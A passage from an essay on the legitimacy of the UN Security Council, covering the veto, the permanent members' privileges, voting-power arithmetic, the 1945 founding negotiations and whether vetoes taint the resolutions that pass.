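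Approval then informs two audiences, foreign leaders and ordinary citizens abroad. The leaders generally understand the crisis, but they do not know what the attacker intends to do after winning. Working through the Council limits the attacker's freedom of action, takes time and bargaining effort, and exposes its later conduct to closer scrutiny. A state planning to dominate the region would be unwilling to accept these burdens, so a state that does accept them shows that its aims are limited. The citizens know little about the crisis and have no strong reason to study it, so they rely on the Council's verdict. Thompson cites a poll from January 2003 in which two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

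His main case is the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sought the Council's support at every stage, and the Council adopted twelve resolutions before the fighting began. The last, in November, authorized states to use "all necessary means". American forces could have fought most of the war without help, and the coalition was in some ways a military burden. But almost forty countries contributed personnel, and an American official conceded that the effort at the UN "did not flow from lofty principles". This fits the theory well, but it is less clear how much of the support came from the Council's approval, since Iraq had openly seized a neighbouring state and many governments might have helped anyway.

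Chapman argues in *Securing Approval* that Council approval often increases domestic support for a war, while refusal can be a sign to citizens that the war will be very costly or too aggressive. Who refuses should also matter. Citizens learn nothing new from a veto by a permanent member that opposes nearly every intervention, whereas a veto by the attacker's usual ally would be alarming. Likewise, approval is most informative when it comes from governments that had strong reasons to withhold it.

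Neither theory is about moral permission. A public can rely on an unreliable shortcut, so the moral argument also needs the premise that the Council tends to approve force when the case for it is better. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is evidence for this premise, because the United States and Britain could not get a resolution authorizing it and the weapons they had warned about turned out not to exist. But several governments that opposed the invasion also suspected that Iraq had such weapons and objected mainly to abandoning the inspections. The Council successfully tested whether war was necessary, but its members were not much better informed than the accusers about whether the weapons existed.

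Critics can dispute the premise on several grounds. Governments sometimes vote for a resolution in exchange for aid, or for silence about their own conduct, and a vote traded this way is not evidence of the resolution's merits. How much evidence each extra vote adds depends on how independently the members judged. Opposition between great powers also guards against pretexts only when they disagree about the matter at hand, and members whose interests usually conflict may share an interest in a particular case. If the host of the hypothetical AI training run were catching up with American and Chinese companies, the United States and China might both gain from stopping it, even if it were harmless.

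The Council does not choose its cases impartially either. Chesterman observes that its authorizations in the 1990s depended on a state or group of states already being willing to lead the operation. He also quotes Richard Falk's description of the Council as a "law laundering service" that gives power politics a respectable appearance. Falk's phrase is too strong if the Council regularly rejects bad proposals or makes them less ambitious, as Thompson's account suggests. But the cases that powerful states bring are still a very partial selection, and a weak state with an excellent case may find nobody willing to act on it.

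Refusal is much weaker evidence about a measure's merits than approval. A permanent member may veto a well-founded measure to protect a client, so a failed resolution does not show that the case for it was poor. Some states would accept the loss of such measures. Congyan Cai, a Chinese international lawyer whose views Chesterman reports, argues that small states have good reason to fear the great powers and that inaction can be the lesser evil. That is reasonable for a government more likely to be invaded than rescued, but people facing massacre by their own government would put rescue first.

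The argument also justifies only part of the present Council's design. It supports putting proposals for coercion before a varied panel and requiring broad agreement, but it does not explain why five members should be permanent, let alone why those five should be able to avoid this test when they want to use force themselves. Moreover, to the target state, even an impressive vote is only evidence that the accusation is true, and its government may know that it is false.

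### Peace among the great powers

Without the veto, the Council could vote nine to six to blockade a country with several thousand nuclear warheads, and enforcing that decision would risk a war far worse than almost any wrong it could put right. The veto also gives the most powerful states a reason to belong to the UN, where others can at least argue with them. Chesterman calls the veto the "Faustian bargain" that made the UN possible, and Scherz and Zysset think that including the major powers is probably still the only way to bind them to the ban on force.

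The first premise, that coercing a great power could lead to catastrophe, is hard to dispute. The second, that the veto prevents this, is more doubtful. A vote to blockade Russia would achieve nothing unless some states volunteered to carry it out, and most would decline under any voting rule. Milder measures may not be so dangerous. Many governments have imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since 2022 without going to war with it. Defenders of the veto can reply that a binding resolution would have obliged every other state to join in, leaving no neutrals to trade or mediate, and might have driven Russia out of the UN. This is some reason for a veto over sanctions, but a much weaker one than there is for a veto over force. It is almost no reason for a veto over inquiries or statements of blame.

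It is unclear from the historical record how much the veto has contributed to peace among the great powers. They have avoided a world war since 1945, but they have also had nuclear weapons for most of that time, and attitudes to conquest have changed. Buchanan and Keohane concluded in their 2011 assessment of the Council that few informed observers would give the veto much of the credit.

The Korean War shows what can happen when the Council backs force without real agreement among the great powers. In June 1950 it backed the defence of South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and the Communist government in Beijing had no seat. By the end of the year, Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other. This suggests one way Council approval can bear on whether force is permissible. A war is less likely to spread when all five permanent members are present and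 none objects strongly enough to use its veto, and a state deciding whether to fight should give that a good deal of weight.

Some writers think the Council's main purpose is to keep peace among its five permanent members. Scherz and Zysset describe the "concert" view of David Bosco, a scholar of the Council, which shifts attention from the Council's ability to resolve crises elsewhere to its effect on relations between these members. On this view, a deadlock is not always a failure, because the alternative to a veto might have been a confrontation between them. But the view does little to explain why other states should obey the Council, since a forum that helps five states stay on tolerable terms may benefit everyone without having any right to give orders to the rest.

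If the argument works, it justifies some kind of great-power veto, but not necessarily one held by the present five. It depends on a state's ability to answer coercion with a major war, and which states have that ability changes over time. In 1945 China was poor and on the edge of civil war, and France had just emerged from occupation. Today India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons and no veto. A defender might say that any list will become outdated and that reopening it could wreck the whole arrangement. That is a reason to tolerate the present holders for a while, but it gets weaker with each decade. Giving a veto to every country that becomes dangerous enough would be worse, because it would reward governments for building nuclear weapons.

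The argument that the veto keeps peace among the great powers is weakest as a defence of particular vetoes. At San Francisco the great powers called the veto a solemn responsibility, but Chesterman remarks that they now use it "as of right and often as of whim". In 2022 the United States promised to reserve its own veto for "rare, extraordinary situations", and noted that since 2009 Russia had cast 26 vetoes, China 12 and the United States only four. By September 2025 the United States had cast at least six more on Gaza alone. It is hard to believe that the great powers would have gone to war over a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza, or over the aid convoys into Syria that Russia vetoed. Some vetoes on behalf of an ally are easier to defend, because an attack on the ally could draw its protector into the war.

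There is a case for giving permanent members a legal right to veto freely, together with a moral duty to use it sparingly. If the law allowed a veto only when there was a serious danger of great-power war, somebody would have to decide when that was. A Council majority with that power could overrule the very member that the veto was meant to reassure. Even with a free legal right, a permanent member may be acting wrongly if it vetoes a measure to spare a friendly state embarrassment.

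Reformers have mostly tried to discourage bad vetoes. A group of five small states, including Singapore and Costa Rica, proposed that permanent members explain their vetoes and refrain from using them in cases of genocide and other grave crimes. Scherz and Zysset favour the duty to explain because it would press permanent members to find reasons that other governments could accept. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had a standing arrangement to debate any veto within ten days, but a member willing to accept the embarrassment can still use its veto as before.

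### Two assessments of the Council

None of these arguments is strong enough alone to give the Council a general right to rule, so it makes sense to consider them together with what the Council achieves. Buchanan and Keohane proposed a way to do this in 2006. In their view, a legitimate global institution must not persist in serious injustice. It should also provide benefits that people could not get without it, and its conduct should roughly match its professed aims and procedures. They added requirements about knowledge: the institution should produce reliable information, be reasonably open about its work, and be able to revise its goals and the terms on which it is held accountable. An institution need not meet every standard, but the more it meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

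When they applied this standard to the Council in 2011, the results were uneven. They found the Council secretive but accepted that great powers might never reach agreement in public. No court can review its decisions, and a permanent member that misuses its veto is unlikely to face consequences. The Council had done better at adapting its aims, giving more attention to human rights over the years. They thought its own actions were generally free of serious injustice. Its record on integrity was mixed, with corruption in the programme that let Iraq sell oil for food and long failures to stop mass killing in Bosnia, Rwanda, Darfur and Congo.

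Buchanan and Keohane concluded that the Council is a legitimate institution for decisions about force. The deciding factor was its benefits, for which they relied on research showing that peacekeeping has positive effects overall. That evidence is good, but it only partly supports their conclusion. Peacekeepers usually arrive after a ceasefire and with the host government's consent, so their success is a reason to value the Council but only a weak reason to trust it to authorize war against a government that objects. Buchanan and Keohane also wrote before the outcome of the intervention in Libya, which the Council authorized in March 2011, could be known.

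Buchanan and Keohane denied, however, that the Council has unconditional exclusive legitimacy. An institution has exclusive legitimacy if it is legitimate and nobody else may act in its field without its permission. They argued that the Council has repeatedly failed to authorize justified interventions against atrocities. Its inaction contributed to the disaster in Rwanda, where they put the dead at between 500,000 and 800,000. There is little hope of improvement because the five permanent members will not give up the veto. When an institution keeps failing at one of its main purposes, obstructs others who might fulfil it, and is unlikely to change, people may try to build something better, provided they have a reasonable chance of success and the risk of doing harm is acceptably low. Buchanan and Keohane believed that at least one such alternative was available, in treaties by which a democracy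 would choose in advance who may come to its rescue.

This conclusion allows states to develop a better institution for humanitarian intervention, but it does not allow individual governments to go to war as soon as a resolution fails. It rests on the Council's record with massacres, where the victims are already dying and the facts are often plain, so bypassing the Council over a danger that may never materialize would need a separate justification.

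Scherz and Zysset think that a single standard for all global institutions is too blunt. They start from the value of autonomy, the ability of individuals and political communities to govern themselves, and assess an institution by its purpose, its powers and the procedures that control those powers. A good purpose counts in an institution's favour, and the more it can restrict autonomy, the better its procedures must be. The Council's purposes, keeping the peace and more recently protecting human rights, are important enough to count strongly in its favour. Scherz and Zysset decline to reach an overall verdict because that would require a detailed study of the Council's effectiveness.

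They distinguish three of the Council's powers: deciding on measures in particular crises, making general rules for all states, as in 2001 and 2004, and referring situations to the International Criminal Court. They consider the first partly justified, since the Council reports to the General Assembly, briefs outsiders and can invite affected states to speak. They would give general rule-making to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, and they regard referrals by a political body as incompatible with the impartiality a court needs. On this view, an embargo on one country's data centre would be easier to justify than a resolution ordering every government to license large AI training runs. Moving rule-making to the General Assembly has a practical problem, because the Assembly cannot bind states as the Council can.

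It is odd, though, that the power to decide on particular measures is subject to the lightest requirements, since it includes the power to authorize a war. Scherz and Zysset themselves hold that an institution needs better procedures when it deals with matters more important to people's autonomy, and very little matters more to a community than whether others may bomb it. A general rule affects more states, but a single decision about force can do far more damage to one of them.

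Buchanan and Keohane and Scherz and Zysset also disagree about whether the Council can reform itself. Buchanan and Keohane gave it some credit because its goals had changed. Scherz and Zysset reply that its accountability arrangements must also be open to change, particularly when its powers have grown, and Article 108 lets any permanent member prevent that. They consider the unequal membership a severe problem but think the Council retains some legitimacy, assuming that no fairer and equally effective body is feasible at present. None is feasible largely because the five permanent members would block it. Scherz and Zysset recognize this difficulty and insist that the unwillingness of powerful states should not create binding obligations for everyone else. If they are right, other states may have good reason to work with the Council for now, but the five have a weak case for demanding obedience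 on the ground that there is no alternative.

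## Unequal power: whether the permanent members are a self-appointed oligarchy

If other governments put up with the five permanent members mainly because the five would block anything better, the Council starts to look like an oligarchy, in which a few rule everyone else. UN diplomats sometimes joke about the "hereditary 5", according to Chesterman, who remarks that on paper the Council might pass for "a kind of military dictatorship". Spelled out, the oligarchy objection goes like this:

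1. The five permanent members gave themselves their position.
2. They do not represent the people over whom the Council has power.
3. Nobody can remove them.
4. They are exempt from the coercion they impose on others.
5. A body that such a group rules has no right to coerce anyone else.

The objection also takes for granted that the five rule the Council, when perhaps they only obstruct it.

### How the five got their seats

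In the autumn of 1944 American, British, Soviet and Chinese diplomats met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, to plan a new world organization. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to negotiate alongside China, Japan's enemy, so the Americans and the British talked to the Soviets first and then to the Chinese. Their published proposals gave permanent seats to these four countries and, "in due course", to France. The diplomats could not agree on how the Council would vote, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that at Yalta in February 1945, without China or France. Scott (2007), in *The Participation of the Australian Government in International Debate*, notes that the other governments received their invitations to the founding conference only in March.

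Strictly speaking, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union appointed themselves as permanent members and chose the other two, China and France. James concludes that there could have been no UN without vetoes for those three, but the number of permanent members could easily have been different. Roosevelt for a while wanted a sixth seat for Brazil, while Stalin would have preferred only two permanent members. The United States pressed for China as a counterweight in Asia, and Britain pressed for France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and a fellow colonial power. France first signalled that it would decline, but changed its mind after the American secretary of state courted it.

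The other states had good reason to object. The League of Nations had required unanimity, which gave every member of its Council a veto, and the new Charter would leave only five states with one. When the conference opened in San Francisco in April 1945, seventeen of the forty-four states there proposed changes to the Yalta formula. Their most persistent advocate was Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister. He accepted a veto over sanctions and force, because the great powers would have to do most of the fighting, but he opposed one over the Council's attempts to settle disputes peacefully, which he called "a veto on a talking match". In late May a newspaper report headed *Voting Procedure* cited the New York Times for the view that the small nations had the will and the votes to win on this point.

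The small states sent the great powers twenty-three questions about the veto. One asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural and therefore outside the veto. The great powers answered that this decision would itself be subject to the veto. The Soviet government wanted the veto to cover even the discussion of a dispute, and gave way only after an American envoy raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow. The great powers refused to make any other concessions. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the other delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but that they could also say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them.

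The committee voted on Evatt's amendment on 12 June. Ten states supported it (Australia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Iran, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Panama), twenty opposed it and fifteen abstained. In *Evatt to Chifley*, a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, Evatt had predicted that most countries would yield "under great pressure" and hope for improvement later. In another cable with the same title, Evatt (1945) reported that five delegations had been absent and that the abstainers included Belgium, Canada and India, which had declared support for Australia's general position. He called the vote "remarkable evidence" that the conference agreed with him. This was optimistic, because an amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and even with the votes of every abstaining and absent state, his would have had only thirty out of fifty, or 60 per cent.

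The vote on the Yalta formula itself is better evidence of reluctance. The committee approved the formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Only Colombia and Cuba voted against it, so the other eight states that had backed Evatt did not oppose the formula once their amendment had failed. If the two-thirds rule applied here too, the abstainers could have defeated the formula by voting no, because thirty is just under two-thirds of forty-seven. Some Spanish American delegates later resented the suggestion that they had let it through under pressure. On 25 June the fifty governments present approved the whole Charter unanimously, according to the US State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor*.

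The charge of self-appointment is largely accurate. The other states voted, but in effect they could only accept the organization with the veto or have none. Still, founders nearly always appoint themselves. The delegates who wrote the United States constitution had instructions only to revise an older agreement, but few people now object to the constitution for that reason, because later generations could amend it. How the five permanent members got their seats in 1945 would matter much less if they represented most of the world today, or if other states could replace them.

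### Whom the five represent

The five permanent members have about a quarter of the world's people. China has about 17 per cent, the United States about 4, Russia a little under 2, and Britain and France less than 1 each. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, has no permanent seat, and neither does Latin America. Chesterman points out that the UN's Western group of states has about a seventh of the world's population but a third of the Council's fifteen seats.

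In a broadcast on Christmas Eve 1943, Roosevelt said that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and their allies represented over three-quarters of humanity. He could reach that figure only by counting the people of the colonies, who had no say in the matter. They also had hardly any say at the San Francisco conference, where the most prominent figure from sub-Saharan Africa was Jan Smuts, the prime minister of white-ruled South Africa.

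Population is a crude test of representation. By this measure, the Chinese government represents 1.4 billion people, though they have never had the chance to vote it out. The other four permanent members together have less than 8 per cent of the world's people. The elected seats are no better by this standard, because the General Assembly fills them, and Tuvalu, with about ten thousand inhabitants, has the same vote there as India, with nearly one and a half billion. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaign together for permanent seats, and adding all four would bring the permanent members' share of the world's population to almost half. But India would account for most of the increase, and Africa would still have no permanent seat.

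Chesterman thinks there is no serious argument that the Council is representative, and asks instead whether it needs to be. Finding a threat to the peace is a political judgment, and governments with different neighbours, allies and histories will disagree about which dangers justify an embargo or a war. The Council's membership therefore matters more than it might if the Council only applied clear rules to plain facts. Under Article 24, the Council also acts on behalf of all UN members. A body that makes such judgments for other states should include more of them, so the charge that the five are unrepresentative is serious, though the ten elected members partly answer it.

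### What each vote is worth

How far the elected members can make up for this depends on how much voting power they have. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this power. Applied to the Council, their model has the fifteen members support a resolution one at a time, in random order. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that its support turns the resolution from a losing proposal into a winning one.

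An elected member can be decisive only if it arrives ninth and all five permanent members are among the eight ahead of it. Its chance of arriving ninth is 1 in 15. The eight ahead of it could be any of 3,003 possible groups drawn from the other fourteen members, and 84 of those groups consist of the five permanent members and three elected ones. The index of an elected member is therefore

1/15 × 84/3,003 ≈ 0.0019.

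The ten elected members together have about 0.019 of the total voting power, and the five permanent members have the other 0.981, or about 0.196 each. By this measure, one permanent member has as much power as 105 elected members.

These figures come almost entirely from the power to block resolutions, so they are weaker evidence of an oligarchy than they seem. The five permanent members still need the votes of four elected members to pass anything, so any seven elected members can withhold their votes and stop a resolution that all five want. *Power, Procedures, and Periphery* (Cai, van den Herik and colleagues, 2024) cites two lawyers, Michael Wood and Eran Sthoeger, who regard the voting rules, including this power of the elected members, as the principal check on the Council.

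If every Council member voted by tossing a coin, a proposal would pass about 2.6 per cent of the time under the present rules, and about 30 per cent of the time if any nine votes were enough. Governments do not vote at random, but the comparison shows that the veto mainly makes the Council act less often.

The index probably understates the power of elected members because it ignores abstentions, treating a permanent member as either supporting a resolution or blocking it. Only three permanent members voted for the Haiti force in 2025, so the resolution needed votes from six elected members instead of the four it would have needed with all five permanent members in favour. In theory, nine elected members could pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained.

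The index also ignores friendship between states and the pressure they can apply, which mostly help the permanent members. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had the same index score. But the United States could generally gather enough votes to defeat a proposal without vetoing it, while the Soviet Union had to use its veto. Scott explains that people came to call this American advantage the "hidden veto". A permanent member can also reward or punish an elected member outside the Council, for instance by giving or cutting aid. Seven elected members could resist this influence if they stayed together, but they come from different regions and each needs good relations with the permanent members after its term ends.

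A permanent seat gives a state power apart from the veto. Chesterman considers permanence and the institutional memory it brings more important than the veto in day-to-day work, because elected members serve only two years and need time to learn how the Council functions. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) lists 264 proposals vetoed between 1946 and September 2025, but no list or formula could count all the proposals that governments never put forward because they expected a veto.

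The word "oligarchy" is misleading if it suggests that the five permanent members command the Council, but they do have almost complete control over who is safe from it. They cannot impose coercive measures on whomever they like, because a resolution also needs the votes of at least four elected members. However, each of the five can veto measures against itself or its allies. Over time, the Council is therefore likely to coerce none of the five and few of their allies, and other states will learn whom it is safe to offend. A permanent member can also prolong coercion by vetoing a proposal to lift sanctions that have no end date.

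### Amending the Charter

The five also control the rules that give them this power. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the UN's members, now 129 states, must vote for an amendment to the Charter. Two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members. Evatt argued at San Francisco that the agreement of three of the five should be enough, because the delegates were writing the Charter during a war and could not know what the world would need later. The great powers refused. The states that had yielded on the veto, hoping the Charter could be improved, found that each of the five could veto improvements too. President Truman nevertheless assured the closing session that the Charter had not been poured into a "fixed mold".

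Under Article 109, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine Council members can also call a conference to review the whole Charter. No permanent member can veto the call, but here too, any changes take effect only if all five ratify them. The Charter required the Assembly to consider at its tenth annual session whether to hold such a conference. At that session, in 1955, the Assembly decided to hold one when the time was right, but no such conference has met.

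Expelling a permanent member is no easier, because Article 6 requires a recommendation from the Council, which the member concerned could veto. The League of Nations had expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and James reports that Stalin resented this and cited it when he insisted on a broad veto. The UN came closest to removing a permanent member in 1971, when the General Assembly transferred China's seat from the government in Taiwan to the government in Beijing. The Assembly could do this because China remained a member and the only question was which government represented it.

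The only successful change to the Council's membership shows that the permanent members can give way under pressure, although it took nothing directly from them. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to add four elected seats, China was the only permanent member in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five had ratified the change by 1965.

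India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, argues that it even helped them. According to the Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026), he told the General Assembly that the enlargement had changed the ratio of permanent to elected members from 5:6 to 5:10 and so strengthened the five's relative power. The voting arithmetic only partly supports him:

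| | Before 1965 | Since 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent and elected members | 5 and 6 | 5 and 10 |
| Votes needed to pass a resolution | 7 | 9 |
| Elected members the five need | 2 | 4 |
| Elected members who can block the five | 5 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| Index of each permanent member | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| Index of each elected member | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |

Harish is right in the sense that a permanent member's power index used to be 91 times that of an elected member and is now 105 times. The ratio rose because more elected members now share their group's power. As a group, though, the elected members gained power, because the five permanent members now need the support of four elected members to pass a resolution instead of two, and a smaller proportion of the elected members can block one.

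Talks on further enlargement have gone on for decades, and UN diplomats long called the working group on the subject the "Never-Ending Working Group". The present negotiations, based on a 2008 General Assembly resolution, have been through seventeen cycles without an outcome. In October 2026 Harish complained that a small group of countries was using demands for consensus as "a disguised, de facto veto" (IANS, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026). The group, Uniting for Consensus, is led by Italy and includes Pakistan. It has kept the negotiators from adopting even a text to negotiate over. Harish pointed out that the 2008 resolution calls only for "the widest possible political acceptance", which is less than consensus.

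The countries he was complaining about can do this without being permanent members. The five could block an amendment at the final stage, but they have hardly had to, because other states cannot agree on who should get a seat. Permanent members have found this convenient. Chesterman notes that the United States has endorsed permanent seats for Japan and Germany since 2000 and for India since 2010, without backing a formal proposal. The claim that nobody can remove the five is therefore legally true, but they are not solely to blame for the lack of reform.

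The leading reform proposals may also fail to make the Council less of an oligarchy. India insists that new permanent members must have the veto for as long as the veto exists, because otherwise they would be "second-class". Giving them the veto would be fair to India, but it would enlarge the group of states that the Council can never coerce and make agreement harder. In the coin-tossing example, giving a veto to one of the ten elected members would cut the chance of passing a proposal from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent.

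The sanctions committees give some idea of what a wider veto might be like, because they decide by an unwritten rule of consensus. Any of the fifteen members can block a name from being added to a sanctions list, often without explanation, so each has a Shapley-Shubik index of one-fifteenth. Harish also objects to this practice. IANS recalls that China has at times used the rule to shield Pakistan-based militants whom India wanted on the list. India usually has no seat on the committees, so the members' equal vetoes did not help it.

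### Immunity by design

The most damaging charge against the five permanent members, and the easiest to prove, is that they are exempt from the Council's power. In 1943 Sumner Welles, a senior American diplomat, said that no power, "great or small", could have a right to veto action against its own aggression, but two years later the Charter gave the permanent members that right. Cai and colleagues describe the Council's inability to act against an offending permanent member as "legal design". Russia's 2022 veto of a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine is another example.

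At least one of the five permanent members saw early that the veto could protect its own interests. A French diplomat cabled Paris that a veto might sometimes be an annoyance but could also prevent the Council from "meddling unduly" in affairs that France considered its own. Midway through the San Francisco conference, French troops entered Lebanon and Syria without the consent of either government.

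The immunity also protects the permanent members' friends. In June and September 2025, according to SCProcedure's list, the United States vetoed drafts on the Middle East that all fourteen other members supported. The five are also hard to hold accountable through international courts. Chesterman notes that only Britain among them accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with significant reservations, and only Britain and France have joined the International Criminal Court.

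One reply is that the immunity would exist whatever the Charter said. Anne Peters, who wrote the conclusion to the volume by Cai and colleagues, observes that no legal rule stops other states from fighting Russia in Ukraine's defence. They hold back partly because they fear a nuclear war. She compares them to a police officer who could lawfully overpower an armed man holding hostages but does not try because people might die. On this view, the voting rule only reflects existing power, and abolishing it would not make Russia easier to coerce.

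That is a good answer where war is concerned, but condemning or sanctioning a permanent member would not require fighting it. Because the veto also blocks these measures, the Charter gives the five considerably more protection than their weapons alone would.

Many national constitutions protect a serving president from prosecution or a member of parliament from being sued over a speech. This immunity usually ends when the person leaves office, covers only official acts, or can be lifted by another body. A permanent member, by contrast, keeps its seat indefinitely, can use its veto to protect conduct of any kind, and is the only one that can give up that protection.

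The exemption also affects how the Council treats other states. A government that might face an embargo has a selfish reason to insist on good evidence, exceptions for medicine and a clear way to get the embargo lifted. The five permanent members lack this reason because they will never face one. The elected members do have it, and at least four of them must agree to any resolution. How well this protects a target depends on how willing those four are to hold out for better terms when the five want a quick vote.

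### The five as trustees

Some lawyers try to justify unequal power by attaching duties to it. Peters discusses the international lawyer Devika Hovell's argument that the Council is a fiduciary of the international community, meaning that it holds power for the community's benefit, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. If Hovell is right, the Council must inform and consult the people it acts for, give them reasons and account to them afterwards. A permanent member would breach a duty of "non-exploitation" whenever it cast a veto out of self-interest rather than to keep the peace.

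Government statements from the time give this some support. At San Francisco the great powers declared that nobody should assume they would use the veto "wilfully to obstruct" the Council. In December 1946, after the first Soviet vetoes, the General Assembly voted 36 to 6, with 9 abstentions, to ask the permanent members to make every effort to keep a single member's veto from hindering the peaceful settlement of disputes. In a 1948 debate, according to a United Nations record, Australia complained that the Soviet Union openly used its veto to defend a minority of states and had forgotten its obligation to act on behalf of all states.

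The Soviet position was understandable, since a state that expects to lose nearly every vote will want some protection against the majority. Congyan Cai likewise fears a "tyranny of the majority" without a veto to balance majority voting. Peters would prefer to protect minorities by treating the Charter's purposes and principles as constitutional limits that no ordinary majority may override. This would be fairer because it would protect every state, not just the five permanent members and their friends. But someone would have to decide when the Council had crossed those limits, and a great power might not trust anyone else to do so.

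Peters finds Hovell's account persuasive but concedes that it fits badly with practice, because permanent members have voted out of self-interest throughout the Council's history. On a more conservative reading of the Charter, they may pursue their own interests by any legal means, as elected members may. A selfish veto does not necessarily break the promise of 1945 either, since a state can cast one without meaning to obstruct the Council as a whole.

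The trustee account is more useful for criticizing the five permanent members than for defending them against the oligarchy objection. It answers the charge of self-appointment well, because children do not choose their trustees and nobody thinks less of a trustee for that. It answers the other charges much less well. A court can remove a trustee who takes the trust's money for himself, and a trustee should not normally decide a question on which his own interests conflict with the child's. If the permanent members are trustees, each should abstain when its own conduct is at issue, even under Chapter VII, where Article 27 does not require it.

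Treating 188 countries as wards is also somewhat condescending, and the word "trustee" has an awkward history at the UN. The Charter created a trusteeship system for dependent territories, but it covered Allied colonies only if the colonial power volunteered them, so Britain and France did not have to hand theirs over.

The permanent members come closest to accounting for their vetoes in the General Assembly debate that follows each one. Peters regards this debate as a kind of hearing at which the member has to explain itself. Harish doubts that the debates have done much good, and told the Assembly that the large number of vetoes since they began "tells a contrary story". A duty to explain may still be worth having, but it is a weak form of accountability if members face no other consequence.

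### From privilege to a right to coerce

The Council could still have a right to coerce states even if every factual charge against the five permanent members were true. The objection is strongest against a duty to obey the Council. A target can reasonably ask why it should defer when five states will never have to, and neither the bargain of 1945 nor the idea of trusteeship provides a very good answer.

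A permission to coerce depends less on who gives it than on how dangerous the target is, what the coercion will do to other people, and whether something gentler would work. If a passer-by takes a drunk man's car keys, the man is not entitled to have them back just because nobody ever takes the passer-by's keys. The five permanent members' privileges are a reason to distrust the Council's judgment of these three factors, and so to demand better evidence, but they do not make that judgment wrong.

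The objection also applies to the most likely alternatives. A state that bombs its neighbour without asking the Council is also self-appointed. The people it bombs did not elect it and cannot remove it, and if it is powerful enough nobody will punish it. A coalition of such states is no better, because it can exclude any government that disagrees. John Bolton, who became the American ambassador to the UN in 2005, once said that if he were redesigning the Council he would have "one permanent member". Someone who rejects the Council as an oligarchy can consistently ask for a fairer institution, or for less coercion by anyone, but has little reason to prefer coercion by one powerful state.

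## Approval: whether the veto taints measures the Council does pass

Defenders of the Council can reply to the oligarchy objection without praising the five permanent members. They can argue that a veto only allows a member to block measures, not to impose them. When the Council imposes an embargo, at least nine members have voted for it and no permanent member has voted against it, so the power to veto seems to have made no difference.

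Any resolution the Council has passed would also have passed with the same votes if no member had a veto, because it had the nine votes it needed. Anyone who would trust a Council without a veto to authorize a measure therefore has to explain how an additional requirement could make the measure worse. Suppose a hospital panel approves risky operations by majority vote, but any of five senior surgeons can forbid one for any reason, including spite. This rule gives patients a serious complaint if they are denied an operation they need, but not if their operation goes ahead.

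This argument defeats the claim that the veto alone makes every resolution illegitimate. But it assumes that members would have voted the same way on the same drafts without the veto, which is sometimes untrue. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted to protect its personnel from the new International Criminal Court. Less than two weeks later the Council adopted Resolution 1422, which shielded personnel on UN missions from the court for a renewable twelve months if their states had not joined it. White objects that the Council did not explicitly find any threat to the peace and that nothing in Chapter VII could support the decision. The United States had used its veto of one measure to obtain another. More often, a sponsor writes exemptions into a draft to avoid a veto, so the resolution that passes differs from the one most members wanted.

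### Unequal enforcement

If a police force arrests drunk drivers from out of town but lets local ones go, an arrested outsider can complain that he is treated worse than equally drunk locals, but he can't complain that he did nothing to deserve arrest. The police could correct the unfairness by arresting the locals too, whereas letting him drive on would only make the roads more dangerous. The unfairness therefore gives the police a duty to stop the locals without giving the outsider a right to drive.

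Malaysia's foreign minister made this kind of complaint in November 1990, when the American secretary of state, James Baker, was seeking votes for a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. According to an excerpt from Baker's memoir, published as *Baker Twists Arms of Yemen, Colombia and Malaysia* (1995), the minister said that the Council also needed to discuss Israeli aggression against Palestinians, and Baker refused to link the two issues. The minister had a point about unequal treatment, since Baker expected that the United States might have to veto a draft on protecting Palestinians in the occupied territories. But this did not strengthen Iraq's claim to Kuwait or make the Kuwaitis need help any less.

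Unequal enforcement matters more when coercion is meant to deter others than when it is meant to stop a present danger. An embargo meant as a warning makes people suffer partly to deter other governments, but governments protected by a permanent member know that the warning does not apply to them. The embargo therefore brings less benefit than it would under an even-handed Council while causing the same suffering, so it may be too harsh even if it would have been proportionate under such a Council.

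Selective enforcement can also injure the target directly. Suppose two hostile neighbours are both building missiles, and the Council embargoes only the one with no ally among the five permanent members. That country is then less safe than if the Council had embargoed neither. It can object to the embargo itself, and not only to its neighbour's exemption. Similarly, police may start stopping outsiders on weaker evidence if no local has to fear the same treatment. Some of the outsiders they arrest will then be innocent, and arresting more locals would not help them.

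### Measures that outlast their support

An embargo can last for years, and the case for it may weaken in that time. If it has no end date, one permanent member can keep it in force even if the other fourteen Council members want to lift it. The lawyer David Caron called this power the "reverse veto" in 1993.

The defenders' reply fails here because it relied on a resolution still passing if nobody had a veto, and without a veto this embargo would have ended. The embargo's support on the day of the vote also does little to justify continuing it, since members agreed to keep it until the country disarmed, not until one permanent member was satisfied with the country's government. The target also has less reason to disarm if it expects the embargo to continue regardless.

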